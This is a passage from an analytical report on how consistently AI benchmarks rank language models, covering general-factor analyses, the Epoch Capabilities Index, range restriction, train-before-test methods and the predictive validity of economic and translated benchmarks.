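| Epoch's wider set of benchmarks | about 50% | just under 0.5 | about a third |

Part of the variation comes from the choice of benchmarks. Krakauer's five benchmarks are all question-and-answer or short programming tests. Epoch's wider set left out benchmarks from before 2023 and included tests of operating a computer, understanding video and playing the factory-building game Factorio, so its tasks have less in common than Krakauer's. Epoch also had to estimate many missing scores from the five most similar models, which makes its figure less certain.

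Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three neuropsychological tests for AI models and found another exception to the usual pattern. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but one of the tests, a set of visual puzzles with a missing piece, correlated with that average at only 0.09. They tested at most ten models, so the 0.09 is imprecise. Still, standard benchmarks may agree partly because their makers tend to test similar things.

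The share also seems to have fallen over time. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from April to September 2024, and 64% among later ones. The decline coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and improved most on hard mathematics and science.

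However, the three periods contain only eight, seven and four models, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. The last figure is especially weak evidence, because four points always lie fairly close to some line. With four models, even four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component that explains roughly 60% of the variance on average.

### The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

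PCA needs a complete table, which rarely exists. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method that Epoch uses for its Capabilities Index (ECI), which can handle missing scores. It assumes that one number describes each model's capability, and predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

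C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The function σ turns the difference between them into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. They rise faster on a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard than on one whose tasks range from easy to very hard.

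Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They fit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. This lets them compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks.

The zero point and units of the scale are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. New results can change an older model's score even when its own data have not changed. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in Epoch's data from September 1, 2026 and 162 in Lee's later analysis.

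A residual is a model's actual score minus its predicted score. Suppose models A and B have capabilities of 2.6 and 2.5 on the original scale, and a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4. The predicted scores are σ(0.4) = 60% for A and σ(0) = 50% for B. If A actually scores 53% and B 55%, their residuals are −7 and +5 points, and B ranks above A on the benchmark, the reverse of their order on the index.

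As long as every slope is positive, the more capable model has the higher predicted score on every benchmark. Any change in ranking between benchmarks therefore comes from the residuals, which combine sampling error, differences in test conditions and real differences in what models are good at.

The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variance in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the equation's accuracy because Ho and colleagues fitted it to the same scores. Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

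### The Claude component

Epoch found a similar pattern using a PCA that had no information about who made each model. The second component gives positive weights to tests of office work (The Agent Company), computer use (OSUniverse and OSWorld) and playing Factorio. It gives negative weights to two visual tests and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The five highest scorers on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o.

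The second component is only borderline significant, because Epoch found it barely larger than the second components of random tables of the same size. But there is similar evidence in Ho and colleagues' software and image results, and in a later comparison of many generations of Claude.

Krakauer also found smaller groups of benchmarks within the general factor. With the first component removed from the five benchmarks, competition mathematics (MATH) still correlated with hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) at 0.59, and school mathematics (GSM8K) with short programming tasks (HumanEval) at 0.53. Correlations between the two groups were negative, as low as −0.80.

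Some of this is an artefact of removing the overall level from the five tests. The remaining scores add up to about zero, which forces their average correlation to about −0.25, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24. The positive correlations within each group are harder to explain this way. They suggest that a model can be unusually good at a family of related tasks, which would also help explain why benchmarks from the same category agree more.

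The general factor could reflect one underlying ability or vendors' decisions to train for many skills at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case, so this evidence does not settle which explanation is right.

### Separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering

Epoch also publishes versions of the ECI for particular fields. The mathematics and software versions use subsets of the benchmarks in the general index, while the cybersecurity version adds benchmarks of its own. A model receives a value only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about a model's capability.

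All the versions use the same scale as the general index. If a model scores 155 on the general index and 160 on the mathematics version, its mathematics results are what one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. The 5-point difference works like an average residual for mathematics, expressed in index points.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the general, software and mathematics scores of successive Claude models. In most generations, the software score was above the general score and the mathematics score was below it. The mathematics gap may be closing, because it was at most one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

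This difference between fields affected first place in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra led the general and mathematics indexes and Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering. In Lee's analysis, Astra was 4 points better in mathematics and 2 points worse in software than its general value, while Fable 5.1 was 3 points better in software than its own general value. As a result, Astra led by 2 points overall but trailed Fable 5.1 by 3 in software.

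These differences are small on a scale that runs from about 54 to 166. Epoch AI calculates that the best models' scores have risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so Fable 5.1's 3-point lead in software corresponds to two or three months of progress.

### How samples that span years inflate agreement

The main objection to these correlations is that their samples mix old and new models, and almost any two benchmarks will rank an old model and a new one in the same order. The correlation can therefore be high even if the benchmarks disagree completely about models of the same age.

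Suppose half of the models in a sample are old and half are new. Within each half, scores on two benchmarks are unrelated, but the new models score higher on both by an average of three times the standard deviation within each half. Over the whole sample, the variance between the halves is 1.5² = 2.25 and the variance within them is 1, so the correlation is 2.25/3.25 = 0.69, which is close to the values that Epoch found. Yet the order differs between the benchmarks for half of the pairs of models from the same generation, as expected by chance, compared with only about 3% of the pairs that combine an old and a new model.

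This effect appears to some extent in Krakauer's data. The first component of scores on the four benchmarks accounts for 93% of the variance when all periods are pooled, but only 64% to 92% within individual periods. In the set of five benchmarks, release date alone explains 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark.

Epoch AI says the same problem partly explains some of its high correlations. It points to FrontierMath and METR Time Horizons (which measures how long a task models can complete), two benchmarks on which current models do differ. Fiction.liveBench, by contrast, covers only models since December 2024, a period short enough that other benchmarks might well rank some of them differently.

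But release date cannot explain all of the agreement. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. Models that did well for their release date on one benchmark tended to do so on the others. The correlations between these deviations were all still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance.

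That still doesn't isolate models of similar strength, because large and small models are released at the same time. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed open models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard and found that the dominant factor in their results appeared to be a proxy for model size. A buyer who has already ruled out old and small models has removed the differences in age and size that make benchmark rankings agree most.

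### The range-restriction formula

Range restriction is the fall in a correlation when only models of similar strength are compared. To calculate its size, we can first rescale the scores on a general index and on a task to a standard deviation of 1. If the two sets of scores correlate at r, each model's task score is r times its index score plus a deviation of its own, and these deviations have a variance of 1 − r².

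Now keep only models with similar index scores, so that the standard deviation of the index falls to a fraction u of what it was. The part of the task variance that the index explains shrinks from r² to r²u², but the models' own deviations are as large as before. The new correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For r = 0.73 and u = 1/3, the numerator is 0.243 and the denominator is √(0.467 + 0.059) = 0.725, so the correlation falls to 0.34. The expected flip rate rises from 24% to 39%, by the conversion in the first section.

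| Remaining spread (u) | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 24% |
| 1/2 | 0.47 | 34% |
| 1/3 | 0.34 | 39% |
| 1/4 | 0.26 | 42% |
| 1/10 | 0.11 | 47% |

A third is a plausible value for u, though nobody has measured it for this purpose. In Epoch's data from September 1, 2026, the standard deviation of the ECI is about 20 points across all of the roughly 230 models since 2023, about 5 points (a quarter of that) across the models from 2026, and about 2 points (a tenth) across the ten highest-ranked models. However, the models behind Epoch's correlation of 0.73 probably didn't cover the full range, in which case the correlation would fall less from 0.73.

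The formula also assumes that the index measures capability without error. Two ordinary benchmarks each have their own errors, so their agreement falls more when the models are closer in capability. If the spread of capability shrinks to a fraction u of its original value, the correlation between the benchmarks falls from r to ru²/(1 − r + ru²). For r = 0.73 and u = 1/3, the correlation is 0.23 and the flip rate is 43%.

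The ECI agrees better with the benchmarks it contains, with a median rank correlation of 0.90. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation, it corresponds to a flip rate of 14%, which would still rise to 31% if the spread fell to a third of its size. The ECI should agree less with a task outside the index, because the 0.90 comes from comparing the index with benchmarks used to build it.

### What this means for a choice between current leaders

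A buyer comparing only current leading models should therefore expect far more flips than the published correlations imply. At a flip rate of 39%, the model that ranks higher on the index is better for the task in about six of ten pairs, compared with the five expected from guessing.

One such flip involves GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, which came out within about five weeks of each other in summer 2026. Sol has the higher ECI, at 161 to Grok's 156, but on AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, Artificial Analysis measured 67% for Grok and 60% for Sol.

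An index remains just as informative about any particular pair of models when the range is restricted, though. With a correlation of 0.73 in the full sample, two models whose index scores are one full-sample standard deviation apart have a 22% chance of flipping, and two models a tenth of a standard deviation apart have a 47% chance. Removing all the other models from the list changes neither figure. The overall flip rate rises only because a shortlist of leading models consists mostly of close pairs.

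The size of the gap is therefore more useful than the rank, and the gaps among the leaders are often smaller than the index's uncertainty. Mantell and Stewart reported that two models shared first place in October 2026, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied just behind them. Epoch's 90% intervals for the top models of that summer extended about 3 points in each direction. The interval was 158.7 to 164.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 158.9 to 164.7 for Claude Opus 5. An index can justify leaving out a model 20 points below these two, but it gives almost no reason to choose between them.

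## How unequal training for a task reorders models

Two models with the same general ability can score differently on a task because one was trained more on that kind of task. Suppose models A and B would both solve 70% of a set of spreadsheet tasks after thorough training on such tasks, and model C would solve 75%. If only A's developer trained for spreadsheets, the released models might score 70% (A), 57% (B) and 62% (C), which puts A first. If B and C then got the same training, C would lead and A and B would tie. Unequal training is therefore one reason a model's rank on a task can differ from its rank on a general index.

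### Practice and leaked test items

Developers can give a model practice at a task during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe developers who add instructions and worked answers to the pretraining text, or choose the text by how much it improves benchmark results. The researchers call this "training on the test task" and consider it legitimate, unlike training on the test's own questions.

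A few dozen training examples of a task may be enough to affect a model's score on it. *Task Contamination* (2023) compares Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built on the same LLaMA base, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Vicuna, whose training data had 33 examples of this task, improved on the base model by 10.6%, while Alpaca, whose data had none, improved by 3.1%. The two datasets differed in other ways too, so the 33 examples may not explain the whole gap.

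Much of the practice now comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces what worked. The tasks run in an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the startups that supply them, and found that office workflows, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, were a major area of growth. A task typically costs $200 to $2,000. An exclusive deal, which gives one developer's models practice that its competitors' models lack, costs four to five times as much as a shared one.

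This practice doesn't always carry over to a buyer's own software. Surge AI, which sells such environments, warns that a model can adapt to the tools or grader of one environment without improving at the underlying skill. Testing the model on new tasks from the same environment would not reveal the problem.

Leaked test items also raise a model's score, but memorising the answers doesn't make it better at the task. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the usual training measurements can't distinguish a leak from real improvement, so testers need withheld or newly written questions. Developers can also search their training data for copies. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. Such a search can find copied or paraphrased items, but it doesn't remove the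 effect of training on similar tasks. That training helps a buyer with the same kind of work, so a ranking flip it causes is real, whereas one caused by leaked items disappears on new questions.

### How practice explained the lead of newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. They then trained every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the difference shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, which was not statistically significant.

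Another experiment deliberately recreated the gap using only the older models. Copies trained on the same material scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. The lead disappeared after both groups received further training.

Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. Newer and older models did about equally well on ARC and HellaSwag in their usual format, which checks which answer a model rates as the most likely continuation. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to choose one, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. This lead mostly reflects skill at multiple-choice tests, and memorised answers are unlikely to explain it because the questions were the same in both formats.

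The adjustment also changed the order of model families. On MMLU and GSM8K, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models scored higher than the Llama 2 and Pythia models, relative to the computation used to pretrain them, but after equal training for the tasks no family was clearly ahead.

### Train-before-test, step by step

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned this adjustment into a method for ranking models. They applied it to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks of language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine:

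1. Choose a benchmark that comes with at least 1,000 training questions separate from the test.
2. Fine-tune a copy of every model on those questions. Each copy goes through them five times, and the researchers try three learning rates, which set how strongly each example changes the model.
3. Keep the version of each model that does best on a separate set of validation questions.
4. Run these versions on the test questions and rank them.
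5. Start again from the original models for the next benchmark, then compare the rankings from every pair of benchmarks.

After the extra training, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the flip rate fell from 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. One of the largest changes was on Natural Questions Open, a test of factual questions without answer options. Its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%.

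Tau still rose from 0.58 to 0.77 when Zhang and colleagues counted statistically insignificant differences as ties, so sampling error doesn't explain the improvement. Putting five solved examples in the prompt, a weaker form of preparation, raised tau only to 0.61.

The fine-tuning could also have created an order of its own. To check this, the researchers ranked the models before fine-tuning by how well they predicted Wikipedia articles, research abstracts and forum questions from 2025, all written after the models' release. For base models, this ranking agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at an average tau of 0.78, so the fine-tuning seems to have revealed an order that already existed. For models that had already learned to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51.

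### Models of the same size still disagree

The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and so wide a spread raises agreement by itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared models of similar size:

| Parameters (billions) | Tau before | Tau after | Flip rate before | Flip rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 31% | 18% |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 24% | 22% |
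| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 28% | 15% |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 33% | 29% |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 41% | 36% |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 43% | 29% |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 | 24% | 12% |

Equal training improved agreement in every group, but it removed only about one flip in nine among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Range restriction again explains the small effect. Zhang and colleagues found that the first component after equal training follows pretraining computation, which varies much less among models of one size.

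A simple model separates the two effects. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a shared ability, with variance A, and a part specific to the benchmark, with variance P. The specific part includes practice, real differences in aptitude and sampling error. The correlation between two benchmarks is then

r = A / (A + P)

If we reverse the first section's conversion with r = sin(πτ/2), the figures for all 61 models imply that equal training cut P, the benchmark-specific part, from about 0.37A to 0.08A. That is a drop of about four fifths relative to shared ability, A. For the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, P fell from 2.4A to 1.3A, so the benchmark-specific part was still larger than shared ability. These ratios are rough because the groups are small, some with as few as five models. Even so, a buyer comparing similar models shouldn't expect equal training to put them in the same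 order on every task.

### Equal training without a training set

Many specialised benchmarks have no training questions, and the choice of substitute data affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. Their own method uses reinforcement learning on the test questions, almost entirely without the correct answers:

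1. Take one question with its correct answer. The model answers it many times, and training rewards the correct attempts. This teaches the format.
2. Give the model the remaining test questions without their answers. It answers each one 32 times, the most common answer counts as correct, and training rewards the attempts that match it.
3. Test the model and mark its answers against the real ones.

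Wang and Heckel applied this to open models on GSM8K, which asks for a number, and MathQA, which asks for the letter of a multiple-choice option. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Under the normal model, the flip rate fell from about 30% to 13%. These results cover only one pair of benchmarks, and the difference in format probably increased the initial disagreement. GSM8K already agreed well with a similar benchmark, and the method preserved that agreement.

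Training on the test questions could make a model good at only those questions. To check this, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a mathematics benchmark and tested them on the other half, where the models did almost as well.

The method also reduced the lead of models fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning over their base models. One Llama-based base model had a published score of 0.6% on MATH500, while its fine-tuned version had 50.0%. After the method was applied to both, the base model scored 40.5% and the fine-tuned version 46.3%. But the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, stayed ahead of their base models, so their advantage seems to go beyond familiarity with the test.

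On a benchmark of hospital diagnoses, the small medical model MedGemma-3-4B improved from 69.4% to 86%, and the ranking of the models changed. Training for this test began with four solved cases, one for each illness. This first step is essential when the task is unfamiliar. Without it, another model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because its answers only had to match one another to earn the reward.

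Majority voting is a poor signal for programming because agreement among answers does not reliably show that they are correct. Wang and Heckel have not yet extended the method to agents, and the benchmarks in Zhang and colleagues' study are mostly multiple-choice. So neither study tested equal training on the office workflows that developers now buy practice for.

### One ability or many

Epoch AI offers two interpretations of the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers pay to improve them.

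The two interpretations differ most in what they predict for tasks that no vendor targets. If one general ability determines performance on every task, models should rank on such a task much as they do on the general index, and each stronger release should do better without special training. If the abilities are separate, a high index score does little to predict performance on the task, and a new release may not improve on the last one.

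The train-before-test evidence contradicts the strict form of both readings. Practice on multiple-choice questions gave newer models a lead on MMLU that disappears when the format changes, which couldn't happen if one ability were all that mattered. Giving every model the same practice also strengthened the general factor, when it should have weakened it if the factor came only from vendors training for the same skills. The evidence better fits a mixture of the two, with pretraining providing a shared ability and practice determining how much of it a model shows on a particular task. An index would then be least reliable on tasks that some vendors have trained for much more than others.

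The evidence for a shared ability is weaker for the current leading models because it comes largely from comparisons between small and large models. Models may also learn little more than the format of a test from short fine-tuning, so running a long office workflow could still be a separate ability that takes far more training. Epoch AI considers the Claude component slight evidence for many separate abilities, and suggests developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. One founder told Barber and Denain that practice on mathematics tasks transfers less well to other abilities.

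Epoch AI proposes testing the readings by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark, one that developers have not trained for, follow the general factor. One candidate is its own test based on Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that leading models scored far below an expert, who completed 20 of 21 objectives, and didn't improve over repeated games. It concluded that models were still fairly limited by what they had trained on, which favours the reading that models have many abilities.

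Later models did much better. Average scores first passed the human median with GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Astra's jump relied on a card that let it skip much of the game's strategy. Earlier models had used the card without fully exploiting it, and Epoch AI has since banned the card. Claude Opus 5.5, another leading model, achieved five more objectives in one setting when it had ten games instead of two, so models have also begun to learn from repeated play.

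This progress on a game that vendors probably don't target is weak evidence for an ability shared across tasks. Outsiders can't tell whether developers trained on similar games, and progress over time doesn't show that models released around the same time rank in the order of their index scores.

### The order as delivered and the order after fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary testing for models that will be used as delivered, and train-before-test for models that someone will adapt. A buyer who uses a model as delivered benefits from the training its developer already gave it for the task, so in the spreadsheet example A is the right choice. If the buyer plans to fine-tune the model on enough spreadsheet tasks, C is the better starting point because it would score higher after equal training, even though it scores 8 points lower at first.

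Buyers today can rely on the principle more safely than on the exact figures, because the models studied are old. The 61 models all came out before 2025, have at most 14 billion parameters and include GPT-2 from 2019. The 56 models in the earlier study go up to 70 billion parameters but are similarly old. Today's leading models have had far more reinforcement learning, which could make their training for a given task more unequal, or less so if all vendors buy similar training tasks. Some commercial vendors also make fine-tuning difficult, so outsiders can't easily measure how much of one leading model's advantage over another comes from training for the task.

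## Whether general benchmarks predict the order on specialised tasks

Predictive validity is how well the order of models on one test predicts their order on work outside that test. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the correlation between the two sets of ranks, and argues that buyers need it more than the average score. The paper cites an analysis of six benchmarks for AI agents, which found rank correlations between benchmarks from 0.32 to 0.85. Under the normal model, these correspond to flip rates from 39% down to 17%.

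A test can predict how models rank without predicting their scores. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) tests library cataloguing on documents written by AI models. It ranks 24 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that software can compare. Their ranking at sorting these documents by subject agreed with their ranking on Project Gutenberg books at a Kendall's tau of 0.76, and with their ranking on real catalogue records at 0.65, so 12% and 18% of model pairs switched order. But a simple classifier trained on the artificial documents scored 0.88 out of 1 on new documents of the same kind and only 0.32 on the Gutenberg books.

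### Two tests of economic benchmarks

Economic benchmarks imitate paid work. The best known is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), with tasks based on professionals' own work. If such benchmarks measure something that a general index misses, buyers should look at them separately.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, tested whether general benchmarks predict the order on specialised tasks, using the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from July 6, 2026. The data cover 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, but the main results rest on the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ³-Banking (multi-step banking workflows) and τ²-Bench (conversations in which an agent uses software tools to meet a request). The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents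 and following instructions. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79, which converts to a flip rate of about 20%.

The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own:

1. Remove the trend over time from each benchmark's scores, as Krakauer did.
2. Split the remaining variation into components, as in principal component analysis. The variance of a component is its eigenvalue. Each rescaled benchmark has a variance of 1, so the twelve eigenvalues add up to 12.
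3. Repeat this with tables of random numbers of the same size. Keep a component as a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the random ones in the same position.
4. Check whether the four economic benchmarks all depend mainly on one of these factors. Zhu required a loading, which measures this dependence, of at least 0.40.

Only one factor passed the third step, so the economic benchmarks could not form a separate factor. The result was the same with the trend over time left in. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79% of the total, and the second was 0.91, below the 1.57 required to pass.

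Zhu also extracted three factors despite this result. All four economic benchmarks then loaded mainly on the same factor, at 0.50 to 1.01. But this extra factor was not purely economic, because AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, loaded on it at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks.

The predictive test checks whether several factors forecast an economic benchmark better than a single index does:

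1. Remove one economic benchmark, such as GDPval, from the table.
2. Set aside a fifth of the configurations. Use the others to estimate three factors from the remaining eleven benchmarks.
3. Fit two linear formulas for the GDPval score, one using the average of the eleven scores and the other using the three factors.
4. Forecast GDPval for the configurations set aside and compare the errors. Do the same for each fifth of the configurations and each economic benchmark.

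The average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in the economic scores, the three factors explained 81%, and a forecast from release timing and model scale explained 46%. If we treat these shares as squared correlations, the expected flip rates are 16% for the average, 14% for the three factors and 26% for timing and scale.

The three factors reduced the mean squared error of the forecasts by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on scores with a variance of 1, a small but statistically clear improvement. The forecasts improved clearly for three of the four economic benchmarks, with τ²-Bench the exception.

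### Why the two tests disagree

The structural test found no separate economic factor, but the predictive test found that a single index leaves out some information about economic performance. Both can be true because the tests have different thresholds. The second eigenvalue is 0.91, and with only 96 configurations, random numbers often produce a larger one, so the second component fails the structural test. But it accounts for 37% of the variance that the first component leaves unexplained (12 − 9.53 = 2.47), which is large enough that it can improve forecasts.

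Using three factors also improved forecasts of the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, slightly more than for the economic benchmarks. All twelve benchmarks seem to share some structure beyond general ability, which is a reason to look at their individual scores as well as the index.

However, the improvement depends on the forecasting method. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors predicted all four economic benchmarks less accurately than the simple average did. Those methods were also less accurate than the linear formula when they used the average alone, so the linear result probably deserves more weight.

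A more important limitation for buyers is that the forecast for each economic benchmark used the other three. Forecasting GDPval partly from Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking is easier than forecasting it from academic tests alone, which Zhu did not try. The 16% flip rate therefore applies to tasks that resemble some of the benchmarks in the index, and would probably be higher for tasks unlike any of them.

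Individual models can also score far above or below their forecasts. The three factors explained 88% of the variance in GDPval scores, the most for any of the four, but Grok 4.3 without reasoning still scored more than one standard deviation above its forecast, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was among the models furthest below theirs.

### Forecasting the order of newer models

The Epoch Capabilities Index describes each model by one number, so it predicts the same order on every benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found that two numbers per model predict scores better. They collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method gives each benchmark two weights and forecasts a model's score from the weighted sum of the model's two numbers.

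When a forecast uses two numbers for each model, the order it predicts can differ between benchmarks. Suppose model A has 2.0 and 1.0, and model B has 1.8 and 1.6. On a benchmark that weights the two numbers by 1.0 and 0.1, A leads by 2.10 to 1.96. On one with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, B leads by 2.40 to 2.20.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores and forecast them with a median error of 4.6 points. The forecasts put 92.1% of model pairs in the right order. That would be a flip rate of about 8%, but the count allows a margin of five points, so it is a poor guide to how often close competitors flip, and they are the pairs most likely to do so. The remaining error may be hard to reduce with public data because testers use different scaffolds.

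*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) tested forecasts for 44 systems released after June 2026. Published scores on other benchmarks put 83% of pairs of systems in the right order, a flip rate of 17%.

Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because newer systems tend to be better. In an older set of systems, ranking by release date alone ordered 64% of pairs correctly. For the 44 newer systems, Shan and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate each system's accuracy from its name and a few public facts. Its estimates were right for 8 percentage points more of the pairs than release date was, but for fewer than the published scores were. The published scores therefore improved on release date by more than 8 points, which means release date was right for less than 75% of the pairs.

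Claude predicted the order better than release date did only when comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems with those of other developers. Within either group, it did no better. A forecast can therefore be right about most pairs of systems and still not help a buyer choose between two leading vendors.

### Shared content

Benchmarks predict each other better when they require the same knowledge. Translated tests are a useful example because developers often translate an English benchmark instead of writing one in the target language. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on machine-translated versions of MMLU and on tests originally written in five Nordic and Baltic languages.

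| Original test | Content | Kendall's tau | Flip rate | Top five in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 5.5% | 5 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | School exams | 0.88 | 6% | 5 |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Exam questions | 0.87 | 6.5% | 5 |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | Norwegian culture, geography and news | 0.85 | 7.5% | 4 |
| Danish citizenship tests | Knowledge of Denmark | 0.82 | 9% | 3 |
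| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Exam questions | 0.72 | 14% | 3 |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 24.5% | 3 |

The translated test predicted exams best and facts about Sweden worst. The Estonian INCLUDE result is less certain because that test has only 224 questions.

Strong models do well on almost any test, so part of this agreement doesn't depend on the tests' content. To account for this, Thellmann and colleagues first predicted each model's score on the original test from its size and its reading comprehension in that language. Adding the translated MMLU score reliably improved the prediction for four of the seven tests. The prediction improved most for Skolprov, where the MMLU score explained another 13% of the variance, and didn't clearly improve for SwedishFacts.

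But a benchmark on a related subject does not always predict the order of models on a task. Gevers and Daelemans compared commonsense benchmarks with tasks that should require the same unstated knowledge. Averaged over the tasks, the Spearman correlation was between 0.25 and 0.38 for accuracy, depending on the benchmark, and between 0.08 and 0.21 for a measure that gives each answer category equal weight. These correlations convert to flip rates of about 37% to 47%.

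On average, a model moved 5.7 to 7.3 places between a benchmark ranking and a task ranking. If the two rankings were unrelated, the expected move would be 7.7 places for the 23 models in this study, using the formula (n² − 1)/(3n) for n models. The top three on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically shared only about one model.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. WinoGrande, a benchmark of ambiguous references, had a correlation of 0.88 with a task about characters' false beliefs, which corresponds to a flip rate of 15%. Gevers and Daelemans suspect that this task was easier to predict because its questions resemble those of the benchmarks. Sarcasm and indirect requests depend more on context and the speaker's intent. Matching benchmarks to tasks by type, such as social or physical reasoning, did not improve prediction overall.

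These figures may not apply to current leading models. All 23 models tested date from 2022 to 2024, and nine had not been trained to follow instructions. Each task had only 31 to about 200 items, so sampling error must account for some of the flips in model order.

### Question format and grading

Two tests of similar content can rank models differently if their questions or grading differ. Thellmann and colleagues classified 95% of the Danish citizenship questions and 98% of SwedishFacts as culturally sensitive, yet the flip rate was 9% for the Danish test and 24.5% for SwedishFacts. SwedishFacts was the only one of the seven tests without answer options. The study can't separate the effect of this format from the effect of the specific facts tested, but local content alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

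Rewording a benchmark can have a similar effect. WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, but WinoWhat, a paraphrased version meant to test the same ability, had a correlation of 0.35. The flip rate rose from 15% with WinoGrande to 38% with WinoWhat.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) found that the source of the questions also matters. The study tested ten models on work activities such as writing program code, using both requests from real chatbot users and AI-generated requests. An AI judge compared each answer with a reference model's answer.

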